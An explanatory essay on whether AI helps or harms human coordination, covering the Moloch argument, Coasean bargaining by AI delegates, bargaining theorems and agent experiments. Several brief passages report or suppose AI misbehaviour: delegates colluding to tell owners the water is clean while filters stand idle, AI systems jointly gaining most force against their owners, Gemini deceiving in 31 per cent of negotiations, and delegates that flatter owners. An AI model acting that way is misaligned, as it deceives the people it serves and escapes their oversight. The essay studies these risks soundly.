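# Whether advanced AI strengthens or weakens humanity's capacity to coordinate

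## Coordination problems and the claim that technology makes them worse

Coordination means arranging many people's actions so that they fit together. It can fail because of ignorance or ill will, but it can also fail among people who understand their situation and want the same outcome. In a coordination problem, each party does best by acting alone, yet all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Overfishing, arms races and air pollution are standard examples. Game theorists often reserve the term for milder cases, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by departing from an agreement once it exists. A group's coordination capacity is its ability to find partners, agree on terms, check compliance and make promises binding.

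Some writers expect advanced AI to strengthen humanity's capacity to coordinate by making bargaining easier, compliance checkable and promises binding. The opposing argument is older than today's AI systems and concerns technology in general. Its best-known statement is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and Alexander uses the name for incentives that trap people who would all prefer something else. He concludes that technological progress will end in competition that strips away everything people value unless they make an extraordinary effort to prevent it.

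### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's clearest example comes from his earlier *Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017. A thousand companies each own one fish farm on the same lake, and each farm would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste fouls the water and lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, they earn nothing. Then someone invents a filter that removes one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every owner runs one, every farm earns $700 a month.

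One owner, Steve, gets tired of paying and switches his filter off. He now earns $999, and the other 999 farms earn $699 each. In general, when *k* farms run without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly income with a filter | Monthly income without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
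| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, a net gain of $299 whatever the other owners do. Defection, which means breaking or refusing a cooperative arrangement for private gain, is therefore each owner's best choice. But each filter that is switched off costs the lake's 1,000 farms $1 each, or $1,000 in total, to save one owner $300. Once more than 300 owners have defected, even the defectors earn less than they did when everyone filtered, yet defecting is still each owner's best choice.

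Steve notices this once four hundred farms have stopped filtering, and he proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and one by one they disconnect their filters too. The pact failed because nothing stopped signatories from leaving it. It was still worth having without Mike, since on these figures any group of more than 300 farms would gain by filtering even if all the rest refused. Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. Dividing the lake into private parcels would not help, because waste drifts across property lines, which is why Alexander chose fish farming as his example. He sees the same problem in the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where every crew feared that its rivals would take whatever it left.

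The lake is one of fourteen examples in *Meditations on Moloch*, but Alexander is mainly concerned with a harsher kind of coordination problem, the multipolar trap, in which many competitors face each other and any who refuse to sacrifice a shared value are outcompeted. He illustrates it with rats on an island, who compose music and make art while food is plentiful. Once the island is full, any group that gives up art to spend more time foraging loses fewer young each generation, and eventually no artistic rats remain. The lake becomes a multipolar trap only near the bottom of the table. An owner who keeps the filter is poorer than the neighbours but still in business with up to 700 defectors, and goes bankrupt with more. The difference affects how much we should fear coordination failures, because a group that is only poorer than it could be can try again later.

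### Four restraints, and what technology does to them

Alexander names four things that hold traps back. The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that reach it first live in plenty until their numbers catch up with the food. He thinks industrial societies are in such a period, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the dream time, and that art and philosophy survive in it because nobody has to give them up to stay alive. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work, and a sect that hopes to outbreed its neighbours must wait nine months for each child. The third is competition that happens to serve people. A coffee plantation has to please customers who can buy elsewhere and workers who can leave, much as a politician has to please voters. The fourth is coordination, meaning agreements and a way to enforce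 them. States supply both, and so do schools that punish cheating and pupils who shun cheats. Alexander calls coordination the one good reason things have not got worse, and the other three bad reasons.

According to the argument that technology makes coordination problems worse, a coordination trap begins when someone gets the opportunity to give up a shared value for a competitive edge, and technology keeps creating such opportunities. For example, no country could race to build nuclear weapons before physicists knew how to make them.

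Technology removes physical limits first. Stimulants keep a slave awake, a GPS tag stops escapes, and a robot needs neither food nor sleep. These changes raise, and eventually remove, the limit beyond which cruelty is unprofitable. The limit on reproduction disappears once minds can be copied. Alexander draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes digital minds multiplying until they fill all available hardware.

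Copying then also removes the excess resources that industrial technology created by raising output faster than people could have children. A population that can double in an afternoon catches up with any surplus almost at once, and those who copy themselves soon outnumber those who don't. Unless everyone agrees to ban copying and keeps the ban, incomes fall to subsistence. This step requires agents that are cheap to copy, so ordinary automation would not cause it. Alexander was writing about emulated human minds. Today's AI agents are already cheap to copy, but they mostly still cannot own what they earn, so the people who pay for the computers decide how many agents there are.

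He argues that the third restraint weakens too. Employers who can replace workers with machines no longer need to offer decent jobs, businesses no longer have reason to please people without wages, and better propaganda makes it easier to win votes without serving voters.

The writer Kaj Sotala had made a related case two years earlier in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). The essay begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, a genome of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220, because any bases that didn't help with copying slowed it down. Sotala thinks human traits are similarly useful only under the constraints that shaped them, and that technology will lift those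 constraints by letting people edit their desires, hand their thinking to outside programs, and copy whichever workers perform best.

Sotala imagines technology that joins brains directly, so that large groups act as one and coordinate far better than any group of ordinary people. He lists this as a loss because no distinct persons would remain. People can therefore give up something they value in order to coordinate better and gain a competitive advantage. Sotala also considers whether Bostrom's proposed singleton, a world in which one body has the final say, could stop this process, and doubts that it would.

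Alexander grants that technology could seriously improve coordination, the fourth restraint, and mentions that the internet lets people find one another and launch political movements. But he says coordination works only when at least 51 per cent of the force is on the side of those coordinating. This rules out coordinating against a real superintelligence, which would hold most of the force almost by definition. He adds that coordination works only as long as nobody has devised a way of making it impossible. His example is untraceable and unstoppable ways of selling goods, which he expects people to regret after enough disasters with biological or nuclear weapons. He concludes that coordination will improve but still fall well short of the task, so he ends by hoping for one benevolent superintelligence, a Gardener. This conclusion, which he reaches without estimating how fast coordination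 or the threats to it are advancing, is the least defended step in his argument and the one on which AI bears most directly.

### Two replies

The two fullest replies are about how often the world meets the conditions that make a trap deadly, and neither disputes the arithmetic of the lake. They are Artir's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, published on Nintil around the end of 2015, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won*, from 2019.

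Mowshowitz objects that competition destroys everything else only when it is perfect. Economists call a market perfectly competitive when it has many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, and free entry and exit. Price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and producers have nothing to spare for any purpose except staying in the market. In *Perfect Competition*, the next post in his series, he accepts that this would wipe out all value outside the contest, but argues that because value remains, competition must be imperfect. He goes through Alexander's examples one at a time, arguing that coffee is not regularly poisoned, most communities get most people to contribute, and most armies take a modest share of national income. He also argues that the harshest arrangements tend not to last, because people with no slack stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure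 and defending norms, and the arrangement then collapses at the next shock.

He does think some real markets are worse than perfect competition. Ride-hailing companies, and airlines at certain times, lost money year after year because they had entered in the hope of later profits and could not easily leave. The expectation of large profits for whoever survives makes these markets so destructive, and it can arise even in industries that are far from perfectly competitive.

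A list of things that have not gone wrong does not refute Alexander, because he also expects people living in the dream time to see good coffee and modest armies. Mowshowitz acknowledges this. He says his reassurance would fail against artificial general intelligence or any similarly strong optimising process, and that a static world with very advanced technology might drift towards perfect competition, with no more shocks to break up its worst arrangements.

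Artir objects that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, when making them 95 per cent selfish would be enough to change the outcome. He cites a 2013 study by Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange to show that even real prisoners often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the two-person version of the lake problem. He adds that most dealings in life repeat, which rewards cooperation, and that research on countries competing for business found no race to the bottom in emissions or environmental certification, though it found some in labour protection. His strongest point is that people, unlike the rats, cancer cells and strands of RNA in the comparison with evolution, can see where a process is heading and sometimes change the rules before they get there. Other parts of his reply look much weaker now, such as his view that the world was moving away from arms races, since military spending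 has climbed steeply.

A little altruism would not be enough to make owners on the lake filter. Suppose an owner values a dollar for another farm as much as five cents for himself. His filter is then worth about $51 to him, $1 for the benefit to his own farm and $50 for the benefit to the others, but it costs $300. He would have to value a dollar for another farm at roughly thirty cents for the filter to be worth its cost. Mild altruism solves problems in which a small sacrifice does a great deal of good, but the filter's total benefit is only about three times its cost.

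Artir relies on a contract here rather than goodwill. The owners sign an agreement that binds nobody until all thousand have signed, and they register it with a court that fines anyone who switches off their filter. Each owner then chooses between $0 without the contract and $700 with it, and once it is in force the fine makes cheating unprofitable. The plan's weak point is that the last owner can refuse to sign unless the others pay. If each of the other 999 pays a sum *P*, the holdout earns 700 + 999*P* and the rest earn 700 − *P*. The lake's total stays at $700,000, but with *P* at $100 one farm gets $100,600 and the others get $600 each. Artir leaves such disputes to the courts. In the FAQ, Alexander had already considered a town whose residents all agree to common rules before moving in, pay dues and submit to penalties, and he concluded that it was simply a government. Artir prefers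 the word "governance" for arrangements that are small, specific and open to rivals. Though they use different names, both men solve the lake problem with an agreement and an outside power that enforces it.

Artir's arguments about the future are weaker. He argues that emulated people could be bound by rights as people are now, and that designers could build a superintelligence that respects rights, which he calls hard but doable. He also restates Alexander's 51 per cent as a share of the people who want to coordinate. Alexander meant a share of force, which is a stricter condition because a very small party can hold most of it. A later LessWrong dialogue, *Meditations on Mot*, argues that the destructive god is the lack of technology, since technology tamed famine. This corrects the impression that progress has mostly worsened coordination traps. But like the other replies, it relies on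 a past in which no machine could outthink or outnumber its makers, and none of the three refutes the claim about where technology leads.

### The four steps of coordination

Alexander's claim depends on how much coordination capacity can grow. In *Coordination, Good and Bad*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, lists ways to improve that capacity, including faster spread of information, clearer norms about what counts as cheating, more effective punishment, and smart contracts, which are agreements that a computer program carries out. Methods like these fit fairly naturally into four steps that a group must complete: finding partners, agreeing on terms, checking compliance and making promises binding. Economists call the money, time and effort spent on these steps transaction costs.

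A group can fail before any bargaining begins because its members cannot find willing partners. Alexander imagines a company with a million customers who each pay it $100 a year, and which makes an extra $10 million from a practice they all detest. A customer who leaves must pay a competitor $50 more and costs the company only $100. A boycott works if more than 100,000 people join, but nobody knows whether enough others will. His essay also describes a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who objects. Everyone hates the rule but obeys for fear of the others. Artir replies that somebody will speak up at a family dinner, the family will find that they agree, and the news will spread from friend to friend. This solves a problem of hidden agreement, provided that nobody in the family reports the person who spoke up.

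Parties who know one another and want a deal may still fail to agree on terms because each wants the others to bear the cost. The holdout on the lake is in this position. Alexander describes a similar problem at climate conferences, where rich countries want poor countries to carry the burden and poor countries want rich ones to carry it.

Verification, or establishing whether a party is keeping an agreement, is harder on the lake than the story suggests. When one owner switches off a filter, every other farm's income drops by a dollar, which normal monthly variation would hide, and nobody can tell from the water whose waste is in it. Alexander's farmers see at once that Steve is doing better than they are, but real competitors seldom show one another their accounts.

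The Filter Pact broke at the last step, commitment. A commitment problem arises when a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one of them could not be held to it later. The King of the Lake and Artir's court both address this problem, but neither is available to sovereign states, which have no court above them that can compel payment.

A group has to get through all four steps, so easing one may change nothing if another is the real obstacle. A perfect record of who filters would not have saved a pact without penalties, and a strict court is little use to owners who cannot agree on who pays. Easier coordination also does not always benefit everyone. Artir writes approvingly of makers of cathode-ray tubes who formed a cartel to wind down a dying industry in an orderly way, though their customers may not have approved. Buterin warns that although everyone coordinating with everyone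 is better than every man for himself, a given step towards more coordination may not be an improvement.

AI can help people through these steps or take the steps itself. Suppose each owner on the lake has an AI delegate, a system that negotiates or acts for one person or organisation, and the thousand delegates draft a filter pact overnight. The owners are still the ones coordinating, and the pact's success depends on whether it serves them. AI systems coordinate with each other when they reach and keep understandings of their own, whether or not the people they work for want or know of them. For example, the same delegates could agree to tell all the owners that the water is clean while the filters stand idle. Joining minds and sharing memories, which Sotala had to imagine for humans, are routine for software, so AI systems may complete the four steps more easily than people can. If they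 did so against their owners' wishes, they could together come to hold more than half the force that Alexander wrote about, even if none of them was a superintelligence.

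## Cheap bargaining through AI agents

Some coordination problems persist only because the deal that would solve them costs too much to arrange. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase studied businesses that harm others, such as a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the factory and its neighbours would negotiate the most valuable outcome, whichever side the law favoured. Economists later condensed this argument into the Coase theorem.

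Suppose the factory gains $5 a day from polluting and its neighbour loses $10. If the factory has the right to pollute, the neighbour can offer it $7 a day to stop. The factory then gains $7 instead of $5, and the neighbour loses $7 instead of $10. Any payment between $5 and $10 leaves both better off. If the neighbour has a right to clean air instead, the factory would have to pay at least $10 for permission worth only $5 to it, so it doesn't pollute. The pollution stops in both cases. But stopping it creates only $5 a day of value, so if bargaining costs the two sides more than that, a factory with the right to pollute will keep polluting.

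Bargaining does not always end a harm completely. The Dallas Fed gives the example of a railway whose trains reduce a farmer's profits. With one train a day, the railway earns $100 and the farmer $90. A second train would raise the railway's profit to $150 and cut the farmer's to $30, so the farmer pays the railway $51 not to run it, leaving the railway with $151 and the farmer with $39. The first train keeps running because it earns the railway more than it costs the farmer.

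The same reasoning applies to the lake. Steve gains $299 a month by switching off his filter and costs the other 999 farms $1 each, so they could each pay him 30 cents to keep it on. If all thousand owners struck that deal with one another, each would pay and receive $299.70, everyone would filter, and everyone would earn $700. This would take 999,000 payments a month, most of which would cost more to collect than they were worth.

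### A delegate for everyone

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), argues that AI can make payments like these practical. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI delegate that learns what its owner wants from her conversations and choices. It might learn that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or that she would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to her commute. Krier would protect this information with methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a fact without revealing the data behind it.

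The delegates then find the people whom an action affects and put a price on the harm. A parent whose child has asthma wants to keep diesel fumes off her street, so her delegate quotes delivery trucks a high fee to use it. If she asks $3 and forty other households ask five cents each, driving through costs $5, and a truck that can detour for $4 will do so. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach hospital quickly, the delegates drop their fees or even pay her to pass. Krier thinks this is better than a ban on traffic, which treats essential and frivolous trips alike.

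Delegates could also form coalitions. If a factory wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents, their delegates could agree almost at once on a single price for accepting the extra pollution. People in poor neighbourhoods, who seldom have the time or money to organise, would gain most. Coalitions would also solve Alexander's boycott problem, since each customer's delegate could promise to leave the company if 100,000 others did. To settle deals, Krier relies on reputation systems and on escrow accounts, which hold the money until both sides have done their part. Courts back up both, although he admits that no court can hold a government to its own bargains.

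Even when communication is easy, one owner can still block a deal by holding out for more money. Krier considers a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. He suggests that the residents form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says residents then do best to enter their true minimum, because everyone receives the same price and an inflated entry can only make the deal fail.

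That holds for most residents but not for whoever asks for the most. Suppose 99 residents would accept as little as $1,000, the hundredth would accept no less than $5,000, and the developer would pay up to $6,000 each. If everyone must agree and everyone gets the same sum, the hundredth resident's entry sets the price. He gains by entering $5,900 instead of $5,000 if he can guess the developer's limit, but if he guesses too high, the deal fails.

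Krier also proposes an "option fee", a regular tax on whatever price a person claims. At a rate of 1 per cent, a resident who says it would take $10 million to win his consent pays $100,000 a year. The fee discourages bluffing, but it also falls on anyone who really would not accept less. Krier would also require a coalition to compensate the people who lose out when it blocks a project, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. He expects other residents to bargain with the holdouts directly.

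Before delegates can bargain, somebody has to decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier calls this "a normative, collective choice" that delegates cannot make for us. The choice affects who ends up richer, and it can also change the outcome, since a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land cheaply because he needs cash. It also affects how much bargaining is needed. If the owners on the lake had a right to clean water, Steve would owe $999 a month in compensation to save $300, so he would filter and no one would have to pay anyone else. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics, which he describes as slow and captured by special interests. His delegates would help citizens deliberate, but the citizens would still have to agree on the rules.

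Krier also accepts that bargaining cannot prevent some acts, such as the release of a pathogen by someone who doesn't want payment. So although he offers his scheme as an alternative to central control of AI, he leaves catastrophic threats to the state.

### Why some good deals fail when talk is free

Krier's delegates would cut transaction costs, but cheaper computing does not remove another obstacle, private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information is an obstacle even in the simplest bargain, in which one seller has one object, such as a house or a pollution permit, that one buyer might want. Each side knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely the various values are for the other side.

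An ideal bargaining procedure would complete every trade in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does. It would also make honesty each side's best policy, leave neither side with an expected loss from taking part, and need no outside money. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can meet all four conditions if the ranges of possible values overlap.

Their proof covers every method of bargaining, including methods nobody has invented yet. Suppose two people, or their delegates, haggle in some elaborate way, and each uses the strategy that works best against the other's. A mediator could instead ask each person for their true value and play that strategy for them. Lying would only make the mediator play the strategy suited to a different value, which would do no better, so neither person would gain by it. Every method therefore has an honest equivalent with the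 same results, which economists call the revelation principle. If no honest procedure is ideal, no other procedure is either, so the theorem also applies to unlimited free conversation between brilliant delegates.

The size of the loss is easiest to see when the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Honesty can be made safe by having the buyer pay the seller's stated value and giving the seller the buyer's stated value. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.7. Neither can get a better price by lying, because the other's statement sets it. But an outsider has to supply the missing 0.3, which is the entire gain from the trade. Over all possible pairs, the subsidy averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy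 is enough.

Without a subsidy, the procedure has to give up some worthwhile trades. In this case, the theorem requires that the buyer's value exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average across the trades that go through. If every worthwhile trade went through, the average gap would be only 1/3, so the procedure has to turn down the trades with the smallest gaps until the average reaches 1/2. If it turns down every trade with a gap below *g*, the rest have an average gap of (1 + 2*g*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *g* is 1/4. The best workable procedure therefore trades only when the gap is at least 1/4. It captures average gains of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84 per cent.

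One simple way of bargaining reaches exactly this limit. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. The seller has a reason to ask for more than their value, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. When both do so optimally, the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.5 then asks for 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though trading would have given them a combined gain of 0.2.

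Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a profit-maximizing broker who controls the only channel through which the two can trade. A company that ran the only AI mediator in a market could be in that position. This broker completes a trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, and keeps half of the resulting gains.

| Arrangement | Smallest gap at which trade happens | Worthwhile trades completed | Possible gains captured |
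|---|---|---|---|
| Outside subsidy averaging 1/6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Profit-maximising broker | 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

These figures come from one convenient case, but the problem is general. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, lists mergers, labour contracts and international agreements among the negotiations that economists want to understand, and describes private information as a serious obstacle to mutually beneficial agreements. A government usually knows much better than its rivals how much it would lose by making a concession, and it has an incentive to exaggerate the loss.

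### Ways round the limit

AI could change whether the theorem's conditions hold. The theorem assumes one buyer and one seller, and the loss shrinks as their numbers grow, because a trader whose counterpart can go elsewhere gains little by bluffing. Delegates that find a hundred possible partners may therefore reduce a loss that they could not remove by negotiating with only one. The loss disappears if the ranges of possible values do not overlap. If everyone knows that the factory gains less than $6 and the neighbour loses more than $8, a price of $7 always works and nobody needs to reveal anything.

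The theorem also assumes that each side correctly anticipates how the other will bargain. Vincent Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015) replaces this assumption with a model, based on experiments, in which people think only a step or two ahead. In the game of written prices, people who think one step ahead are too optimistic about the other side's offer, so they bargain too hard and lose more good deals than perfect reasoners would. People who think two steps ahead are too pessimistic, so they bargain gently and complete more deals. A skilled delegate would presumably behave more like a perfect reasoner, which would help the first group but could mean fewer deals for the second.

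The most promising way around the theorem is to have someone check what each side claims, since it requires payments for honesty only because either party can lie about their value. Suppose an AI mediator, a system that serves all parties to a negotiation impartially, could see from the factory's accounts that polluting saves it $5 and from the neighbour's bills that the smoke costs $10. It could then set the payment at $7.50, and neither side would have anything to lie about. Likewise, a seller who values a good at 0.5 and a buyer who values it at 0.7 would trade at 0.6.

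The parties would have to agree to disclose their finances, but refusing would also reveal information. A buyer who can afford only a low price would gladly prove it, so sellers would assume that a buyer who refused could pay more. Buyers would then have reason to disclose one after another until only the richest had not.

Verification of this kind works for facts that leave records, as a firm's costs usually do. A resident's dislike of noise leaves no record, yet Krier's delegates would have to price it. A delegate's model of its owner might serve as evidence, but an owner who knew that a mediator would consult it could spend months complaining to the delegate about noise that hardly bothered him. Organisations could likewise write internal memos to sway the mediator. So a mediator can recover some of the missing 16 per cent in the uniform case, and it will probably do best where the stakes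 are commercial and the records were written before anyone expected a mediator to read them.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one possible system in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Each party has an AI delegate, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator that can be told secrets without passing them on. Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems, misleading the mediator will sometimes be worthwhile. It aims for a system in which lying seldom helps, or in which it is hard to tell when lying would help. It also acknowledges that today's systems are not secure enough for high-stakes negotiations, and that nobody has solved the problem of delegates that flatter their owners instead of serving their interests.

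### When every customer has a delegate

The theorem concerns two parties who have already met. Delegates would also change how people find one another, and two simulations show how that can go wrong.

In the earlier one, Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan gave each AI agent one good and a wish for another. The agents had several rounds to trade, with one action each per round, and an agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted. Barter worked between two agents, but the success rate fell below 50 per cent with 8 to 12. An apple farmer who wants chickens has to find a chicken farmer who wants apples, or a chain of other traders to connect them, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, from 28 among 8 agents to almost half a million among 1,000.

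Imas and Krishnan then tried adding a central planner, which helped only slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs also helped little, and the IOUs never became money, although the agents recognized in conversation that money would be the sensible solution. When the researchers set up an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in a common currency, every agent succeeded.

The planner's failure is odd, because the exchange satisfied everyone. A workable set of trades must therefore have existed, and a short conventional program with full information could have found it. The language models and the rules of the simulation probably explain the failure better than any deep difficulty with planning. The exchange's success is more informative, because the same agents had failed at barter. Easy negotiation did not produce a market by itself, and the researchers had to supply one.

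Their later simulation, which Krishnan published in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (Strange Loop Canon, 2026), modelled customers looking for contractors. Each customer cared about six attributes to different degrees. Some jobs were easy to describe, such as mounting a television, and others were hard, such as repairing a historic staircase. Customers either filled in a standard form or described what they wanted in their own words for an AI system to interpret. Free descriptions led to better matches, mostly because the system could extract information from untidy text. Its follow-up questions added little. With better information about what customers wanted, a platform could often match people centrally instead of leaving them to search.

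Then the researchers gave every customer an agent. Contractors received five times as many requests, but the share that got a reply fell from 48 per cent to 2 per cent, so customers received about 10 replies for every 48 they had received before. Net welfare fell by 88 per cent. The agents were meant to solve coordination problems, but they created a new one, because each customer gained by sending more messages and everyone lost when all of them did, much as the owners lost when they all switched off their filters.

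Prices recovered most of the loss, because customers with a strong preference could express it through what they offered to pay instead of messaging everybody. Krier's scheme has prices built in, so it would cope better than a free-for-all, though it would give more attention to people with more money. The exact figures depend on how many requests the simulated contractors could handle and how much each reply cost them, and better-equipped contractors would take longer to become overwhelmed.

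Congestion of this kind has already appeared in hiring. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe employers who receive floods of applications because AI has made customised cover letters almost effortless to write. A customised letter therefore no longer shows that the applicant cared enough to write it. Some friction was useful, and platforms may have to restore it by charging for each post or application. Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents that read their pages. Sellers could also respond to AI agents that tirelessly compare prices by making their prices harder to understand.

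Shahidi and colleagues also see large benefits. Economists have long had matching procedures that produce stable pairings, but these require everyone to rank a huge number of options. People find this exhausting, and an agent could do it from a paragraph describing their preferences. Agents could also ask questions that a person may not dare to ask, such as a job applicant's question about maternity leave. If both sides commit in advance to having their agents ask every question the law allows, asking reveals nothing about her.

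It is uncertain how well an agent can stand in for someone. Krishnan and Imas cite the economist Annie Liang's theoretical result that, when personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person leads to a better match than searching through infinitely many AI representations of people, because small errors in each representation add up. Neighbours who only need to agree on a fee for diesel fumes have a far simpler task than people looking for a spouse.

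### What happens when people bargain with AI

Unlike simulated customers, real people can ignore good advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 participants play bargaining games in groups of three. Players held coloured chips, whose values were private and differed from person to person, and had nine turns to propose swaps such as seven red chips for three green. Each participant played three games. In one, an AI adviser recommended each move. In another, an AI coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. In the third, the player could hand a turn to an AI delegate, which acted without asking for approval. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three, and using it was always optional.

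Groups without AI, from an earlier study of the same game, achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible total gain. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, the coach 3 and the adviser less than 1. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10), so the result is suggestive at best. Yet when asked which they would choose for another game, 44 per cent of participants picked the adviser and only 19 per cent the delegate.

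Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the players' caution. In the adviser games, trades that began with an AI proposal produced an average joint gain of 3.2, compared with 2.7 for trades that players devised themselves. But players often ignored or altered the advice and made safe swaps instead, such as one chip for one chip. A delegate's proposals went to the other players unchanged. Trades that people proposed themselves also produced larger gains in the delegate games, about 3.1, perhaps because the AI's offers had led everyone to consider better deals.

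The time limit may explain part of this. Players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond, which left people with an adviser or coach less time to consider its suggestions. The researchers had to use a fast model because a more capable one took over 40 seconds. Advisers might help more if players had more time.

Players in that experiment could not tell which offers came from an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested what happens when people think they know which opponents are AI. They put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two members could settle the division. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but everyone was human and no player knew which label the others saw, so only the labels could explain a difference in how people fared.

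In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round than players labelled as human, £0.73 against £0.88. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers gave 3.3 points to the supposed human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. AI-labelled players also took part in slightly fewer agreements, 83.5 per cent against 88.2 per cent, but about 70 per cent of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. The gap existed even when all three players agreed to the deal, and it did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds.

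In half the design, the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human, which makes that half directly relevant to Krier's proposal. This barely narrowed the gap, which was £0.16 when the AI supposedly acted for itself and £0.15 when it supposedly represented a person, although the data cannot rule out a modest difference. In this game the penalty only moves points between players, so the group loses nothing. But someone who expects to lose 18 per cent by sending a delegate may bargain in person instead, which would weaken a scheme that needs delegates for everyone. The participants were all in the United States and bargained with strangers over small sums, and attitudes may change as delegates become common.

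AI agents also bargain differently from people. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, ran 82 games of conquest, each with one human and three AI players, who could negotiate privately and break any promise. People accepted the first offer in 56 per cent of the deals they closed. In matched games without humans, the AI players did so in 68 per cent of their deals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, did so in 80 per cent. Gemini kept 78 per cent of its promises, compared with 65 per cent for the humans, but it also sent a deceptive message in 31 per cent of its negotiations, judging by its private reasoning.

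The AI players' win rate rose from 22 to 33 per cent when the researchers told them to deceive their opponents where necessary. A game with a single winner rewards betrayal more than ordinary trade does, but the result still gives owners a motive to use less honest agents. If many owners do that, their agents will trust one another less and miss some good deals.

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz model the choice of AI agents as a game. In their example, two firms pick the agents that will negotiate a contract between them. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can also give its agent a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Whatever the other firm does, each does best with the cheap model, and the second does best to add the tool. They earn 3.90 each. If both had used strong models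 without the tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23. The firms therefore face a coordination problem before their agents begin to negotiate.

Banning the tool raises the firms' combined earnings from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm's earnings fall from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would resist the ban unless the first firm compensated it. Madmon and Tennenholtz also show that a mediator can sometimes steer people without spending anything. Suppose two firms must choose the same communication format for their agents, but each prefers a different one. A mediator can promise a bonus to any firm that picks a particular format when the other does not. Both firms then pick that format, so the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

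Experiments with neutral AI mediators go back to the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested in 2024. The system drafted statements of common ground for groups of people who disagreed. Zhu and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can find an AI-mediated consensus clearer and less biased. They also cite a 2025 study by Kobiella and colleagues, in which AI moderation of negotiations among several parties made people see the process as fairer and more efficient. These results are encouraging for groups that need to understand one another. But people discussing a public question have much less reason to mislead a mediator than a buyer who wants a lower price, and people's sense that a process is fair does not show that they have stopped missing good deals. The limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found applies mainly to negotiations like the buyer's, where people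 have more reason to mislead.

### How fast organisations can adapt

Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect of AI agents on welfare is "an empirical question". The experiments so far support that caution, since AI delegates helped small groups in one game but overwhelmed a simulated market in another. The experiments also don't show how much of the potential gain will arrive soon.

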